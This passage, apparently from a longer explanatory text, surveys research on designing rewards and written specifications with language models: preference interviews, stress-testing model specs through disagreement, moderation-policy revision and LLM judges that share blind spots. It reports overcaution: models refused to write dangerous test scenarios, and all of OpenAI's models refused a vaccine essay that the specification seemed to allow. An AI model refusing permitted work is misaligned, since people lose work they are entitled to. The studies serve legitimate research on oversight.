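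A drafted reward could go through He and Dragan's loop, in which a program chooses scenes and a designer approves or corrects the behaviour. It would also be a reasonable starting point for Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' method of repairing rewards through comparisons. The designer model would have to be used carefully, though, because a reward written by a language model and selected by an automatic score is evidence of the designer's wishes only if she has looked at the behaviour it produces.

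### Asking people about edge cases

When the objective is written as text, language models can also generate the test cases. A moderation policy or list of preferences serves as the proxy reward, a particular comment or request as the environment, and the system's answer as the behaviour.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes about what they wanted. Some of the 388 participants answered questions about the articles they would like to read, others about when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and others about which email addresses a website should accept. In one version, the model invented edge cases. It might ask whether *user.name+alias@example.co.uk* should count as valid, or whether someone who can't afford food for their family is right to steal from a large corporation that wouldn't notice.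 In other versions, it asked yes-or-no questions or open ones.

People often gave more than a verdict on the case they were asked about. One participant answered the corporation question with a rule that covers many cases: stealing to feed a family was acceptable, but stealing to get back at the corporation was not.

Afterwards, the participants and the model separately judged a set of new cases. The researchers scored the model by the probability it gave to each participant's answer, so a prediction of 80% "yes" earned 0.8 if the participant said yes and 0.2 if they said no. Interviewing people led to better predictions than asking them to write down their preferences in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten when the measure also rewarded speed. Many of the differences were not statistically significant, including all the advantages over written preferences on the moral questions.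 Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less.

For email addresses, the written preferences made predictions slightly worse than having no information. This may be noise, but some people had written rules they did not follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". GPT-4 read this as a rule about all addresses, but inverse reward design suggests a sensible alternative, which is to treat it as evidence only about the addresses she had in mind when she wrote it.

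This differs from assisted reward design in two ways. The transcript of the conversation took the place of a specification, so participants never saw or revised one. The model also chose its questions by following a prompt to ask something informative and easy to answer, without computing a posterior or information gain. Li and colleagues suggest adding explicit measures of uncertainty.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) builds cases more deliberately, by giving a model two versions of a policy and asking for cases that comply with one and violate the other. One could choose flights the same way to tell Alice's candidates A and B apart. However, a model simulates the people who judge the cases, playing pairs of opposed characters such as a university administrator and a student activist.

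### Stress-testing written specifications

Developers of language models use long documents, called specifications or constitutions, to describe how their models should behave and to train them. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for situations that these documents handle badly. They drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had models write requests in which the two values conflict. One request was for a paragraph telling a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its costs. Doing as asked would conflict with giving good business advice. Including variants that leaned towards one value or the other, there were more than 410,000 requests.

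Twelve models from four developers answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and the researchers measured disagreement by

$$D=\max_{v\in\{v_1,v_2\}}\ \text{SD}\left(r_1^{v},\dots,r_{12}^{v}\right)$$

where $r_i^v$ is model $i$'s score for value $v$ and SD is the standard deviation. They counted a request as hard if $D$ was at least 1.5, which happens, for example, when half the models score 0 and the other half 3. The idea is the same as in Reddy and colleagues' queries, where several reward models disagree: if a text settles a question, models trained on it should answer alike.

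To test this, they checked whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published specification. Three models from different developers judged each answer, which failed if at least two called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| 1,000 requests drawn from | At least one answer fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| All the requests | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Those on which the twelve models disagreed | 60.7% | 3.6% |
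| Those on which OpenAI's five disagreed | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column is the most interesting because if five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules may not permit any answer. Zhang and colleagues read such cases and found contradictions in the specification. For instance, models should assume good intentions and also withhold dangerous information, but some requests for research information make it impossible to do both.

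Disagreement is a useful filter, but the rates depend heavily on the judges, who agreed only about 70% of the time. Among the requests with the most disagreement, all five answers failed in 9.7% of cases when a majority of judges had to object, and in 49.4% when one objection was enough. Zhang and colleagues treat the judges' disputes as further evidence of vague wording. For example, one judge thought a home-school science curriculum without evolution was inaccurate, while another saw nothing false in it.

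The researchers recommend that developers clarify the passages behind the hardest cases, but they did not go on to rewrite the specification, retrain a model and check whether it behaved better. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a continuing process of this kind, in which each provision of a constitution is marked as settled, contested or underdetermined. The paper tests the process with simulated participants and leaves retraining for later work.

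### Revising the text after seeing the cases

The most direct test of the whole cycle on people is Lee and Kahng's *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025). They asked 16 students to write a moderation policy for a campus forum or restaurant reviews. The policy was meant to allow criticism but stop personal attacks, and each student decided how to distinguish the two. A language model then applied the policy to comments.

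The student sees invented comments that are likely to be ambiguous under her current policy, along with the moderator's decision on each. When she marks a decision as wrong, she picks or writes a reason. The system generates three similar comments so she can check whether her reason applies to them too, then suggests a new passage for the policy, which she can edit or reject. It then applies the revised policy to every comment she has judged and shows the old and new decisions side by side.

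Each student also worked on the other topic with a plain editor, which left her to think up test comments herself. After ten minutes with each tool, she labelled 20 real comments that had not been used in the editing. The F1 score measured how well the moderator's decisions matched her labels. It runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the moderator misses comments she would stop or stops comments she would allow. The average was 0.69 with the full system and 0.56 with the plain editor, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.024).

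So behaviour on unseen cases improved, but the study doesn't show how much of this came from seeing hard cases, because the plain editor also lacked the suggested revisions. The students labelled the 20 comments after writing their policies, so the system may have helped partly by making their own judgements more consistent, which would still benefit a designer. The generated cases were harder. Students using the system marked 52% of their test comments as failures at some point, compared with 27% for students using the plain editor.

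In simulations with fixed, artificial moderators, one round of the full process raised accuracy on the real comments from 40% to 50%. Without the reasons and the similar comments, accuracy rose only to 43%, which suggests that fixing single failures does little for other cases. Further rounds of edge cases brought smaller gains, and accuracy had levelled off at about 59% by the eighth round.

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes a similar process at Cisco, which makes software that detects harmful conversations. Several models label conversations according to a written definition, of harassment for example. Where they disagree, another step traces the disagreement to a passage in the definition and drafts a change. A person sees the conversation and the proposed wording, then accepts, edits or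 rejects the change. One definition grew from two paragraphs to more than 300 lines, with explicit rulings on matters such as fiction and criticism of public figures.

On conversations that the team had not used for revision, the long definitions reduced disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57 compared with a one-paragraph version. This is a strong result about consistency, but it doesn't show whether the labels became more correct. It also doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing revisions by disagreement, because it compares a long text with a short one. Berlin and Swanda examined 91 cases where most human labellers disagreed with most models and attributed many to mistakes by the humans, but the humans had read the same document as the models, so a flaw in it would mislead both groups.

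Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether getting model judges to agree more with each other also makes them agree more with people. They had five models judge text against written criteria, found the clauses that caused the most disagreement and clarified them without consulting human ratings. On a collection of news summaries, the judges then agreed with each other more, but their agreement with expert raters didn't change detectably (the rank correlation changed by −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021). On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the criteria the researchers had set in advance.

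The likely explanation is that revising a vague clause can make it precise but wrong. If two programs disagree about whether Alice minds a long layover, adding "layovers don't matter" will end the disagreement, but only Alice knows whether it is true. Results look better when people do the revising. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a model assessed software fixes against criteria that a model had drafted. Its agreement with human raters was only 0.38, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but rose sharply after experts refined the criteria.

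Revisions that improve a text may stop helping when the system around it changes. *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026) reports that switching between two versions of the instructions for an accounting task changed one model's results by about 1 percentage point in one coding tool and about 13 in another. This resembles Booth and colleagues' finding that rewards tuned for one learning algorithm often do badly with others.

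### Cheap cases and shared blind spots

Language models have made hard cases much easier to produce. A student with no ideas can now get a page of awkward comments in ten minutes, and Zhang and colleagues produced more test requests than any team could write by hand. For Alice, the main advantage is that a model could suggest cases her feature list doesn't cover, such as a cheap connection that involves crossing a city with her luggage.

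This moves the difficulty from writing the reward to checking it. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) notes that when a model drafts business rules, the draft can pass every test case and still be wrong in situations the tests don't cover. Alice's first proxy had the same problem.

When one model drafts the reward, invents the cases and judges the results, it can miss the same consideration at all three steps. In a made-up example, a drafter and a judge each miss an important consideration in 10% of tasks. If their oversights are independent, both miss it in 1% of tasks. If the oversights have a correlation of 0.5, both miss it in 5.5%, and if the drafter and judge are the same model, they could both miss it in the full 10%. The Reward Design Agent used one model for drafting and judging, and so did the October 2026 benchmark whenever a method relied on a visual judge.

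Berlin and Swanda insist on using models from different developers, because models from one family share biases. This should reduce the correlation, but Han and Kim's judges came from three providers, and making them agree still did not bring their judgments closer to people's. Most large models learn from much the same public text, so they probably share some gaps.

Direct evidence shows that both the search for cases and the judging can miss things. Zhang and colleagues note that their collection has too few truly dangerous biological and chemical requests, because the models that wrote the scenarios often refused to produce them. They also report that all of OpenAI's models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification told them to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. Zhang and colleagues think this instruction conflicts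 with the rule on factual accuracy, but a search by disagreement would have skipped the case because the models all refused.

People and models can miss the same failure because the evidence doesn't show it, rather than because they share a blind spot. Neither a person nor a model could see the force on the patient's arm in the video, but a force reading would have revealed it immediately. Giving the judge measurements as well as images is an easy fix if someone has thought to measure the right thing.

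For the rest, a person has to check some cases where the models agree. If 2% of those are wrong, checking 150 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Much rarer errors are as hard to find this way as rare failures are in random test drives, so the person again needs help deciding where to look.
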